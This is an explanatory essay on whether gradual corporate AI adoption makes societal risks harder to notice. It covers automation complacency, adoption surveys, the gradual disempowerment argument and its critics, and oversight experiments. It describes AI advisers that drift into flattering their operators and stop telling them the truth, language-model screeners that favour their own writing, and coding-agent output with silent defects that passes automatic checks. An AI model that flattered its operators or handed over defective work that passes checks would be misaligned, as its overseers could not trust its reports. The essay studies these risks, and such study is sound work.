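# Complacency and accelerated AI adoption: does gradual use of AI in company decisions make risks to society harder to notice?

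## How AI enters company decisions, and what it takes to notice a risk

In an AI-assisted decision, software ranks the options, recommends one, or acts subject to a person's approval. Companies make such decisions about whom to hire, which insurance claims to pay and what rent to charge. Most companies adopt the software in small steps, usually for sensible reasons such as saving time or keeping up with a competitor. Some researchers think this gradual adoption is itself a hazard, because people get used to the software and check it less, the institutions that could evaluate its effects fall behind, and harm builds up without any event striking enough to make someone look. Others think slow adoption gives society time to find problems and fix them.

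Hiring shows how AI can enter a decision in small steps. Suppose a recruiter has one vacancy and 300 applications. The recruiter asks a chatbot to draft the job description, including the qualifications, and a recruiting platform scores and ranks the applications against it. The recruiter reads the top 20 and interviews six of those applicants using questions and a scoring guide that the chatbot also wrote. The recruiter then looks over summaries from an automatic note-taker and picks someone. Although nobody overruled the recruiter, no human read the other 280 applications, and the recruiter compared the top 20 on criteria, and partly on evidence, that software supplied.

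In *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, company executive Tony Bader describes this as a gap between formal authority and real influence. There is some evidence for the gap. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, while AI was helping to define the job, write the interview rubrics and summarise the candidates. Many had not freely chosen to use it, because their managers wanted it and applicants were using AI themselves. Most of the 22 had answered a message the researchers sent to 560 people, so the interviews cannot show how common the pattern is. They also cannot show that the software changed who got a job.

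In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each vacancy. Four of the five CVs were about equally good, and the names and memberships on them signalled race. With no recommendation, or a neutral one, people picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, people favoured the same group up to 90% of the time, and in an exploratory analysis earlier experience of hiring made no difference. Because those four candidates were about equally good, almost any three were a defensible choice, and participants could follow the AI without choosing weaker candidates. The bias became visible only because the researchers counted the choices across 1,526 rounds.

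Human judgment can still improve on the AI's. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched CVs by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and that more human deliberation gave fairer results. So it matters whether recruiters keep deliberating once the software becomes routine.

### From advice to action without review

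Software can have three different roles in a decision. At first it gives advice, which a person weighs along with other information when forming a view. Then the advice becomes a default, which goes through unless someone objects. The program may not have changed, but disagreeing with it now takes more work than agreeing, because a person can accept the advice with a click but has to argue for a different decision. Finally, the software acts without review. For example, it sends rejection emails to everyone below a threshold, and a person sees only the exceptions, or perhaps a monthly total.

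Unlike removing the human reviewer, turning AI advice into a default doesn't require a company decision, because it can happen through habit and deadlines alone. This shift is also hard to detect, even from inside the company, because staff who accept nearly every recommendation may have stopped thinking, or the recommendations may be good.

The available figures suggest that most companies have not reached the last step. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the experiment's lead author cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they do not reject applicants without human review. According to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, 64% of the workers who use AI in American small businesses mainly use it for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and only 6% use it to automate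 workflows with minimal human involvement. But these figures rely on people's descriptions of their own practice, which cannot show whether they treat the AI's output as advice or accept it by default. A recruiter who reads every CV and one who glances at the top of the list and clicks will both report human review.

### What the adoption figures measure

Between a fifth and a quarter of companies use AI, according to official statistics. Across the countries for which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has data, 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023 (OECD, 2026). The 2025 share was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Between 19 October and 1 November 2026, 24.2% said they had used it in some business function in the previous two weeks, 61.9% said they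 had not and 13.9% said they did not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*.

The American series needs careful reading because the Bureau has changed the question twice. The economist Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the share of businesses that said they used AI "in producing goods or services" rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) traces the effect on the figures for firms with at least 250 employees. Their share was about 12% in September 2025, about 30% by February 2026 under the new wording, and 40.7% by October. Of these, only the 30% and 40.7% figures are comparable. The second change came on 19 October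 2026, after an executive order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. The share of businesses answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has established that the new name was the reason.

Estimates of AI adoption also depend on whether they count firms or people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI in some form. All three figures can be roughly right, because most American firms are tiny and the 0.9% with 250 or more employees account for 56% of employment. Someone applying for a job at a big company is therefore much more likely to encounter AI than the share of firms using it suggests.

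Many firms that use AI seem to use it only lightly. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. They found that 69% of the firms were using AI, but the executives who used it themselves averaged an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a Census supplement to study American firms that use AI. They found that 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66% use it only to help with tasks. Roughly one business in ten responded to that survey, so these percentages may be imprecise. Bonney and her co-authors also found workers using AI at firms that had never formally adopted it, so some companies' answers may leave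 out their staff's use of AI.

A firm counts as a "yes" in these figures whether an employee once used AI to polish an advertisement or its software rejects job applicants. The word "augment" doesn't separate the two, because software that ranks a shortlist also augments the recruiter's work. None of the figures gives the share of a company's decisions in which software ranks the options, how often a person overrides the ranking, or whether anyone later checks the decisions that weren't overridden. Adoption is growing, though much of it is still shallow, and the statistics don't show how much judgement has shifted to software along with it.

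### Complacency, bias and review

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually after it has worked well for a while. Checking a very reliable system less often than an unreliable one is reasonable, so calling someone complacent requires knowing how often the system is wrong and how serious its errors are, which companies often do not know.

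Automation bias means following automated advice over contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes both forms in aviation and monitoring tasks, and traces them partly to a human preference for mental shortcuts. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, but they are different failures. Suppose a company uses AI to rank job applicants, and the ranking is often wrong. A recruiter who no longer opens any CV below twentieth place is complacent. If the recruiter does open one, sees that the candidate is plainly suitable and still rejects them because of a low score, that is automation bias.

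A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that training alone does not prevent the errors, as summarised in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026). The review treats complacency as a matter of attention, because people give less attention to whatever a machine already handles. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) also discusses this point. If that is right, telling reviewers to be careful will not help much.

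Human review is a step at which a person can inspect, change or reject what the software proposes, whether or not they do. A log with a name and a time beside every approval proves that the step exists, but not that the reviewer looked at anything before approving.

### Harms that the company does not feel

A company has good reason to notice mistakes that cost it money, and some chance of doing so. If its software orders too much stock, the excess sits in the warehouse. The company gets no such signal from an external harm, one that falls on people outside it, such as a rejected applicant who simply goes away.

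One error often harms both the company and someone outside it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated employers who use a language model to screen CVs. In each pool, five summaries written by people competed for four interviews with five versions of the same summaries written by the screening model. An unbiased screener would on average pick two of each, but the models favoured their own writing. When a model rejects a good candidate because of this bias, the employer loses a potential hire and the candidate loses an interview. The candidate doesn't know why they were rejected, and the employer doesn't know it has lost anything and will probably never learn how well the candidate would have done.

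Other harms are invisible to any single company, however attentive, because they show up only when many companies' results are combined. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a screening tool passes 50% of the applicants from one group and 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. An employer with twenty applicants from each group would expect to pass ten and nine. Chance could easily hide a gap that small, since the second group would do as well as the first or better at more than four in ten such employers. Across a thousand of these employers, the totals would be about 10,000 and 9,000. That gap is about ten times its standard error (the typical size of a gap due to chance alone), too large to be plausibly due to chance. About a thousand people would have lost an interview, yet each employer could inspect its own results honestly and find nothing wrong. Wilson and Caliskan (2025),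 in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that harms in hiring can spread through society in this way while common accounts of AI's dangers leave them out.

### Four claims that evidence can test

The statement "Gradual use of AI makes risks harder to notice" is too vague to be true or false. It combines at least four claims, each of which could be true without the others.

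1. Reviewers check less over time. If so, the same people should catch fewer of the software's errors after months of smooth running than they did at the start. If they cut back only where the software is in fact reliable, the claim fails.
2. Companies do not record what they would need to see the problem. To find a bad pattern in hiring, an employer needs to know what the tool recommended, what the reviewer changed and, ideally, how the rejected candidates fared elsewhere. Surveys of company oversight bear on this directly.
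3. Outsiders cannot see it. The outsiders are applicants, patients, tenants, regulators, journalists and researchers. Every case in which one of them found the harm before the company did counts against the claim, at least in its strong form.
4. Small harms add up across companies. The alternative is that they stay small, or that one firm's errors cancel another's, which is more likely when the firms use different software.

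A harm stays hidden only if people inside the company miss it, for the first or second reason, and people outside miss it too. Careless reviewers are probably only a minor problem when a regulator is well informed. The fourth claim affects how much is at stake. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many ordinary steps of this kind, depends heavily on it. But the fourth claim also implies that a harm that is invisible in one company's data can be obvious in data pooled across companies, if anyone is in a position to pool it.

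All four claims could hold after a sudden adoption too, so to blame gradual adoption, one must also show that it adds to the problem. For example, it might give reviewers time to grow used to the software, or remove the sharp before-and-after contrast that would have prompted somebody to ask questions. Any such effect has to be weighed against the extra time that a slow rollout gives people to notice a risk.

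Real cases can help settle whether gradual adoption of AI makes risks harder to notice, if we ask the same questions about each. When did the practice begin? Who was harmed? Who could have seen the harm with the information they had, and who did? How long did it take them to notice, counting from the start of the practice rather than the first headline? What changed afterwards? We ask this last question separately because noticing a harm does not end it. The most useful comparison is between those who could have seen the harm and those who did, because it separates harms that were truly hard to see from harms that somebody had every means of seeing but did not look for.

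Such cases include only harms that someone eventually noticed, because an unnoticed harm produces no lawsuit, investigation or data. The delays in these cases are therefore likely to be shorter than delays in general, but we can't estimate from the cases how much shorter.

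## The argument that ordinary adoption could cost humans their influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They think humans could lose control without the kind of takeover that most accounts of AI catastrophe involve, in which AI systems with their own goals outwit people and seize control. Companies, governments and individuals would replace people with AI because it did the work better or more cheaply, until people could no longer steer the institutions they live under. This could happen even if the AI always did what its operators asked.

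### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts with why companies, markets and governments give people a fair amount of what they want today. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this to two kinds of influence. People have explicit control when they vote or choose one product over another. They also have implicit influence because institutions cannot run without their work. A company needs staff to earn anything, so it has to pay its workers and keep them reasonably content even if its owners don't care about them. Governments likewise need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and people benefit from it without any deliberate effort.

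Suppose a supermarket chain decides to put new dates on old meat. Customers who find out can shop elsewhere, which is explicit control. But the chain also needs several hundred employees to change the labels, and some of them will refuse, resign or call the food inspector. If machines change the labels, the chain no longer faces that resistance. Customers can still shop elsewhere, but they are less likely to learn that they have a reason to, because no employee is there to warn them. So replacing human work can weaken explicit control too, even when formal rights stay the same.

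In a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, applied the same reasoning to governments. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property proved to be the best way to achieve growth. Oil states give this broad historical claim some support, since several of them rely on oil revenue, collect little tax and allow their citizens little say. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and is still one, so good institutions can survive when a government gains another source of money.

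AI could also strengthen incentives that already work against people. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know it is low quality, but producers earn money from views. Giving every producer a loyal and capable AI assistant would not change that incentive, and would probably make clickbait more effective at attracting views.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that governments and voters might fail to protect people's place in the economy, because economic, political and cultural influence depend on one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens who pay none. People who spend much of their day talking to AI systems may come to see these changes as natural. If the losses of influence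 reinforce one another enough, the authors argue, they become effectively irreversible, and people might be unable to get even food and shelter.

Reinforcement can work in either direction, though. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson wonders why the economy, the state and culture, which start out in good order, would not keep each other that way. Feedback alone can't explain why they would decline, because it only amplifies whatever change comes first. The argument also needs something to start the decline, and the most concrete candidate is the incentives that companies face.

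### Why companies would hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues describe four incentives for companies to adopt AI and give it authority. The first is competitive pressure, because a company that insists on human oversight will be slower and more expensive than rivals that don't. The second is scalability, because a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a skilled employee takes years to train and cannot be copied. The third is governance gaps. Labour law and payroll taxes apply to human workers, but software faces few equivalent rules, and regulators move more slowly than the technology. The fourth is anticipatory disinvestment in human skill. Employers and students who expect AI to make a skill worthless stop paying for training in it, perhaps years before AI can do the job, and the resulting shortage of skilled people gives companies another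 reason to use AI.

Suppose five lenders make small loans to shops, and each receives 1,000 applications a week. Software decides every application, and an employee then spends half an hour reviewing each file, at a cost of $20. The software gets 30 of the 1,000 wrong, and the reviewers catch half of those errors. Each error costs the lender $500 on average and the shop $1,500. Reviewing every file therefore costs a lender $20,000 a week and saves it $7,500. It also saves the shops $22,500, none of which appears in the lender's accounts.

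Now four of the five lenders drop the review. Each is $12.50 better off per application and can answer in a minute instead of two days. The fifth lender keeps reviewing everything. It can match its rivals' prices and earn less, or charge more and lose customers. It could advertise its careful reviews, but a shop owner can't tell whether a review is careful, and for 97 applicants in 100 the software had the right answer anyway. The other four have done nothing reckless by ordinary business standards, since the review cost them more than it saved them. But it was worth $30,000 a week to lenders and shops together, and it cost only $20,000.

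The other incentives then make the change harder to undo. A lender without reviewers can double its business by buying more computing power, while the fifth lender has to recruit and train people. It must follow dozens of rules on how it employs those people, but in this example no rule requires lenders to employ them. After a few years, not many young people train as credit analysts, so the fifth lender struggles to fill its vacancies and the other four could not easily bring back human review even if they wanted to.

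The law could remove this pressure to drop review. If it made lenders pay for the harm their errors did to shops, full review would save each lender $30,000 and cost $20,000, so all five would keep it. If it required review, no lender could gain an advantage by dropping it. Lenders could also review only some of the files. Checking a random tenth would cost $2,000 a week and find about 78 errors a year, which would prevent little harm but be enough to show whether the software is getting worse.

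Dropping the review can also be the right decision. If better software made only 10 errors in 1,000 applications, reviewers would catch five, worth $10,000 to lenders and shops together, and the review would cost twice that. Competition pushes companies to drop human oversight only when it costs them more than it saves them, and sometimes that is because the oversight is no longer useful. Kulveit's critics have a harder time answering cases where review is still worth having but most of its value goes to people outside the company.

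In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud predicts that once machines are clearly better than human surgeons, putting a human in charge of an operation will look irresponsible, like letting a child operate while visiting a parent's workplace. Economists typically argue that people would still have work because of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, so there should always be some wage at which a human is worth hiring. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh the gain, just as few companies would want to hire 12-year-olds at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it.

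*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. For the lenders, that would mean one analyst with an AI assistant reviewing 200 files a day while an unassisted colleague reviews 16. The assisted analyst would still sign every file, but the signature would be meaningful only if the analyst could take in enough of each file in a little over two minutes.

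### Why the loss might be hard to notice

Growth can hide a loss of influence. Suppose an economy grows tenfold over some decades, while the share of its output that people direct falls from 90% to 20%. The output they direct would still more than double. Most people might be richer than their parents, and someone who complained about losing influence would have trouble pointing to anything they had lost. The distinction between relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, and absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their own needs, matters because the relative kind could go a long way before anybody felt it.

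Problems can also be hard to notice because every system may be doing what its operators asked. The lending software approves loans quickly and the lender's profits rise. Organisations investigate accidents, complaints and missed targets, but none of these has occurred. Problems also become harder to correct, because the people best placed to object are often those whose work AI has taken over. In the lending example, credit analysts would have recognised a bad rejection.

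These reasons are much stronger for some losses than for others. Mass unemployment would be the most dramatic loss, but it would not be hard to notice, because governments publish figures on jobs and wages every month or quarter and people know when they have lost their jobs. A loss of human influence over decisions would be harder to notice in organisations that still employ plenty of people. For example, a recruiter may still have the final say over a shortlist that software assembled.

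The loss of human influence may not be gradual. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of firms that combine people and AI. Under some conditions, firms gradually reduce the human share of their workforce as AI improves. Under others, an industry keeps its human firms until AI production becomes cheaper, then replaces them all at once. The two can also happen in sequence, with unemployment rising slowly and then jumping. Duvenaud similarly thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment, during which much of the military might become automated, followed by a faster loss of power such as a coup. A coup would alarm anyone, but the slow period would also have mattered because it left people with less control over the state beforehand.

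To make gradual changes easier to notice, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of economic output separately from the shares that go to labour and capital, and tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. The second measure would be useful because none of the official adoption surveys asks about it, but "mainly" is hard to turn into a survey question. A company whose recruiters sign off every hire could truthfully answer that AI makes none of its hiring decisions, even if software chose every shortlist.

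A company could estimate more accurately how much its software is deciding by hiding the software's recommendation in a random sample of cases and comparing the decisions its staff reach with and without it. If the decisions hardly differed, the staff would still be deciding for themselves. The experiment is inexpensive, but a company has little reason to publish the result and some reason to avoid running the experiment at all.

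The paper also proposes a progressive tax on revenue from AI, with the proceeds going to people; rules that require human oversight of important decisions and restrict what AI systems may own; social norms in favour of human control; and AI delegates that represent individuals' interests. It concedes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the diagnosis but finds the remedies too weak. He asks what good oversight will do if the overseers know that they can't judge the decisions and that anyone who slows things down is likely to lose their job. A law that forced the four lenders to restore human review could easily put reviewers in that position. The liability rule might do better, because it gives the lender a reason to want the errors found.

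### Earlier versions of the idea

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control before Kulveit and his co-authors did. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, he argued that machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure, and that other goals will have less influence. A police force might become much better at reducing reported crime than at preventing crime. A company might become better at persuading customers than at helping them understand what they are buying. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because the measurements would look good throughout.

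In a 2023 paper on large-scale risks from AI, the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagine companies in which software first advises managers and soon manages their staff directly. The most automated companies are faster and win more business, and they come to trade mainly with one another, forming what Critch and Russell call a "production web". Their human boards can no longer tell whether the companies still serve anyone's interests, and stopping one company would only hand its business to another. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need to stay alive.

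The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI risks, such as a takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many lesser harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. These harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. In the scenario that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, the economy could instead thrive with little need for people.

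"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and his co-authors, adds the idea of implicit dependence to the arguments made by Christiano and Critch. Companies chased crude targets and ignored harm to outsiders long before AI, so Christiano and Critch both have to explain why this hasn't already ended in disaster. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that it hasn't because every institution needed large numbers of people to keep cooperating. If they are right, that would also explain why AI might be different from earlier machines, which replaced particular kinds of work and left institutions dependent on people for the rest.

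### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that people probably wouldn't lose their influence without fighting back. He thinks the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues treat society as passive, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them lose jobs, status and political influence, and hardly anyone resists. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but expect security forces equipped with AI to contain it.

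Workers have often resisted new technology, which supports Jedlička's argument. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were. Psychologists have also found that people who feel someone is taking away a freedom often try to win it back. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently, and this makes a single worldwide loss of human influence less plausible.

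Jedlička also thinks predictions can be self-defeating. If enough people come to believe that AI will soon transform society, their reaction may change the course of AI before that happens. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control. On this view, warnings about gradual disempowerment could help prevent it.

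This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment will happen smoothly, but it is a weaker reason to relax, because resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička himself says that the early revolts often had little lasting effect, and power looms and threshing machines stayed in use. The screenwriters' strike had some effect because the studios needed their scripts, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to erode this kind of bargaining power. If they are right, people will have to protest while their work is still needed.

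People also have to know what to protest against. The textile workers could see the machines, but a job applicant whose CV no human opened may well blame the economy or their cover letter. Jedlička's critique is therefore stronger against the scenario's visible loss of jobs than against its quiet transfer of decisions inside companies. He concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest breaks out seemingly from nowhere. He adds that some risks become clear only once a technology is deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels. A backlash that arrives decades late would still prove the scenario wrong about human passivity, but the harm would have continued until then.

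Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that AI should also make it easier for people to see what is happening and to coordinate, which could counter the pressure to compete. He said it is unclear which will be stronger in the long run. This position is much weaker than the paper's title suggests, and more defensible.

### Owners and their advisers

The economic objections are harder to answer. If AI took over all paid work, wages would disappear. Unless AI systems could own property, all the remaining income would go to people who own capital. Davidson points out that those people could have AI invest for them, so they wouldn't need to be skilled investors. Even if AI systems earned wages, anyone could make more copies of them, so competition would push the wages down to roughly the cost of running the copies. Governments could also tax AI earnings heavily and give the money to people. Davidson agrees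 that ownership would be extremely unequal, but he doubts that all humans, including those who own the machines, would lose their power.

Kulveit answered in a comment under Davidson's essay that choosing investments is hard when technology is changing the whole economy. Ownership is also only as secure as the state that enforces it, Kulveit argued, so people who live on capital or benefits would depend on the state more than workers do. Davidson wasn't persuaded, replying that everyone's property already depends on the state. Another participant then put Kulveit's point better, saying that people who can work have a fallback that doesn't depend on anyone honouring a promise. They won't starve if they lose their savings, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might.

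Kulveit's other reply is that money can arrive in a person's name without the person having any say over it. The British tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago the king controlled the customs revenue and could spend it, but now he can't. The monarchy is a poor precedent for a loss of power that nobody notices, though, because, as another commenter pointed out, English kings did not lose their power subtly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up most of their remaining power with those examples in mind.

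Mowshowitz has a different argument against relying on ownership. The economist Tyler Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control, and he expects rival AI systems to check one another much as people and countries do now. Mowshowitz replies that humans could lose influence even if AI systems never conspire. He argues that an owner who insists on approving every decision will lose to one who tells the AI to make money and leaves it alone, so in time owners will no longer direct what they own.

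The lending example suggests that this argument reaches its conclusion too quickly. When a lender drops human review, its analysts lose their say, but its owners still collect the profits and can still sell the company or shut it down. Davidson similarly says that he could compete by letting his AI earn as much as possible without supervision, as long as he received the money. But the right to shut down a company is useful only if the owner can tell that the company has started doing harm and cares about it.

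Davidson argues that the leaders of the most powerful states and AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people, would have aligned AI advisers, meaning AIs that do what their operators want and tell them the truth. He says that if the leaders were about to lose control, their advisers would warn them. He thinks the leaders could agree to stop because there are so few of them and each has so much at stake. He also expects the problem to unfold slowly enough for people to deal with it when it appears, which is a version of the general case for slow adoption.

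Duvenaud calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that it's enough. Many people saw the First World War coming and could not prevent it. Similarly, companies grow more bureaucratic even though their employees understand what is happening. He also doubts that governments will let everyone have a fully loyal AI adviser. A government that feared protests would not want AI systems helping its opponents organise them, so officials might get an AI that does whatever they say while the public gets a restricted version.

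Kulveit disputes the idea of a few dozen people in charge. He thinks the head of a large organisation often serves it more than they command it, and that an AI system installed by a government department will be loyal to the department. One of his co-authors adds that leaders might see the danger and accept it. A leader could take a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and lets their AI do as it pleases afterwards. Each person who accepts makes it harder for the others to refuse, because anyone who holds out falls behind in the meantime.

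Davidson tries to build the best case for the other side. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose customers prefer flattery to unwelcome facts. The companies gradually stop offering truthful AI on subjects that make them look bad, and eventually their own staff believe the flattering version. By then no adviser is left to give the warning. Davidson found this more convincing than he expected. He still guesses that the disempowerment of all humans in a world where alignment is technically solved is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He based that estimate on his own judgement after a couple of days' work on the paper, and he had no data to support it.

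Davidson has the stronger argument on whether every human would lose influence: he thinks some would keep it. "Gradual Disempowerment" shows that owners and leaders might lose influence, but it doesn't explain step by step how people with that much money and good advice would fail to protect themselves. If Davidson is right, though, most people are no better off. A small number of owners keep control of an economy that no longer needs anybody else's work, and a rejected applicant or a tenant facing a rent increase has no more influence than under full disempowerment. Their complaints may also be more likely to go unheard, because the people with the power to change things don't suffer from the same problems.

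### Which steps have evidence behind them

Some steps of the argument have more evidence than others. Companies are certainly adopting AI. Laboratory experiments show that people can follow its recommendations very closely, but this doesn't establish that they check less over time. There is much less evidence that competition makes companies abandon human review. Some recruiters interviewed about generative AI said their managers wanted them to use it, which fits the argument but doesn't show that companies are dropping oversight. Most organisations with AI hiring tools still report human review before a rejection, which could mean that competitive pressure is weak or that the review has become a formality.

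The idea that institutions treat people well because they need their work has some historical support, but it is difficult to test. Countries that needed educated workers also had elections, courts and newspapers, so historians can't easily separate the effects of each. AI has not yet made a test possible either. Most of the executives surveyed had seen no effect of AI on employment, so no large economy has come near the point at which institutions could do without people. Any account of what institutions would do then is conjecture, as is the claim that economic, political and cultural losses would reinforce one another strongly enough to overcome resistance.

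Irreversibility is the least certain step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a strict definition of permanent disempowerment, under which people must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation and permanently lost any realistic way of regaining it. Delegating decisions does not meet this definition by itself, since people routinely delegate while keeping the power to change the goals and the rules. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, argues that humans will keep that power because they will go on voting, electing representatives and regulating AI. It is more cautious about the economics and leaves open where the gains from automation will go.

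Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that people can keep all of these rights on paper and still find that using them changes nothing. That is possible, but we can check it while adoption is still under way. We can look at whether people who object to what a company's software does to them can get it changed, and how long that takes.

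## Experiments on people who check automated work

Psychologists were studying how people supervise machines decades before companies used AI to rank job applicants. Much of the early research was about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where a missed fault can kill people.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a plant can make the remaining human work harder. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who typically has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to both jobs. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but an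 operator can copy down a reading without taking it in.

Taking over from a machine is difficult because unused skills fade. An operator who has watched a machine run a process for years may be a beginner again at running it by hand, and will have to do so just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them manually, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills. A plant could therefore run well for years before anyone discovered that its staff could not run it by hand.

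Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. An operator who can't follow the computer's reasoning can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An automatic controller may also compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until the fault is too large to control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, so people would know when to step in.

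### Complacency in a flight simulator

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency directly. Volunteers in a flight simulation had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel, and supervise an automatic system that detected and corrected engine malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers were supposed to spot and correct by hand.

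The system's reliability stayed the same for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. The volunteers whose system varied caught roughly four-fifths of its failures, while those with a constant system caught about a third. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, the volunteers' only task was to monitor the engines, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied.

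In the second experiment, people could detect the failures, but many stopped looking when they had other work and the system gave them no reason to look again. This makes it hard to attribute the misses to blind trust in machines. The result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because the sessions were short and failures came every few minutes.

Parasuraman and Manzey developed this attentional explanation in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. If people look away from the automated task and nothing bad happens, they have less reason to look next time. Missing a failure doesn't break the habit unless they find out they missed it. The same explanation covers automation bias, because someone can look at evidence that contradicts a recommendation without properly thinking about it. The review found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals,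 so adding a second reviewer may give less protection than a company expects.

If this account is right, people are likely to pay less attention to software that works equally well every week than to software whose performance varies. That gives some support to the worry about gradual adoption, in which nothing dramatic happens to draw reviewers' attention away from their other work. But the habit in the experiment formed within half an hour, so a sudden rollout of reliable software could produce it just as easily.

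### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Reviewing AI output in an office differs from watching engine gauges because the output is often a long piece of work that looks finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied how people supervise a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs on its own (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026).

They began by interviewing 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some had decided to check less, while others realised they were doing so only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

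For the main experiment, the researchers analysed results from 36 people who could program in Python, mostly at an intermediate level. Each person completed two rounds of three short tasks, such as calculating club members' bills. They had to use the agent, and they could hand in the code only after it had passed a set of automatic checks. The researchers warned them that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent about it.

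Each round included one task in each of three conditions:

- No defect: the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- Silent defect: the code broke one of the less obvious requirements but still passed.
- Visible failure: the code failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong.

In the billing task, for example, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member, which should leave a balance of zero.

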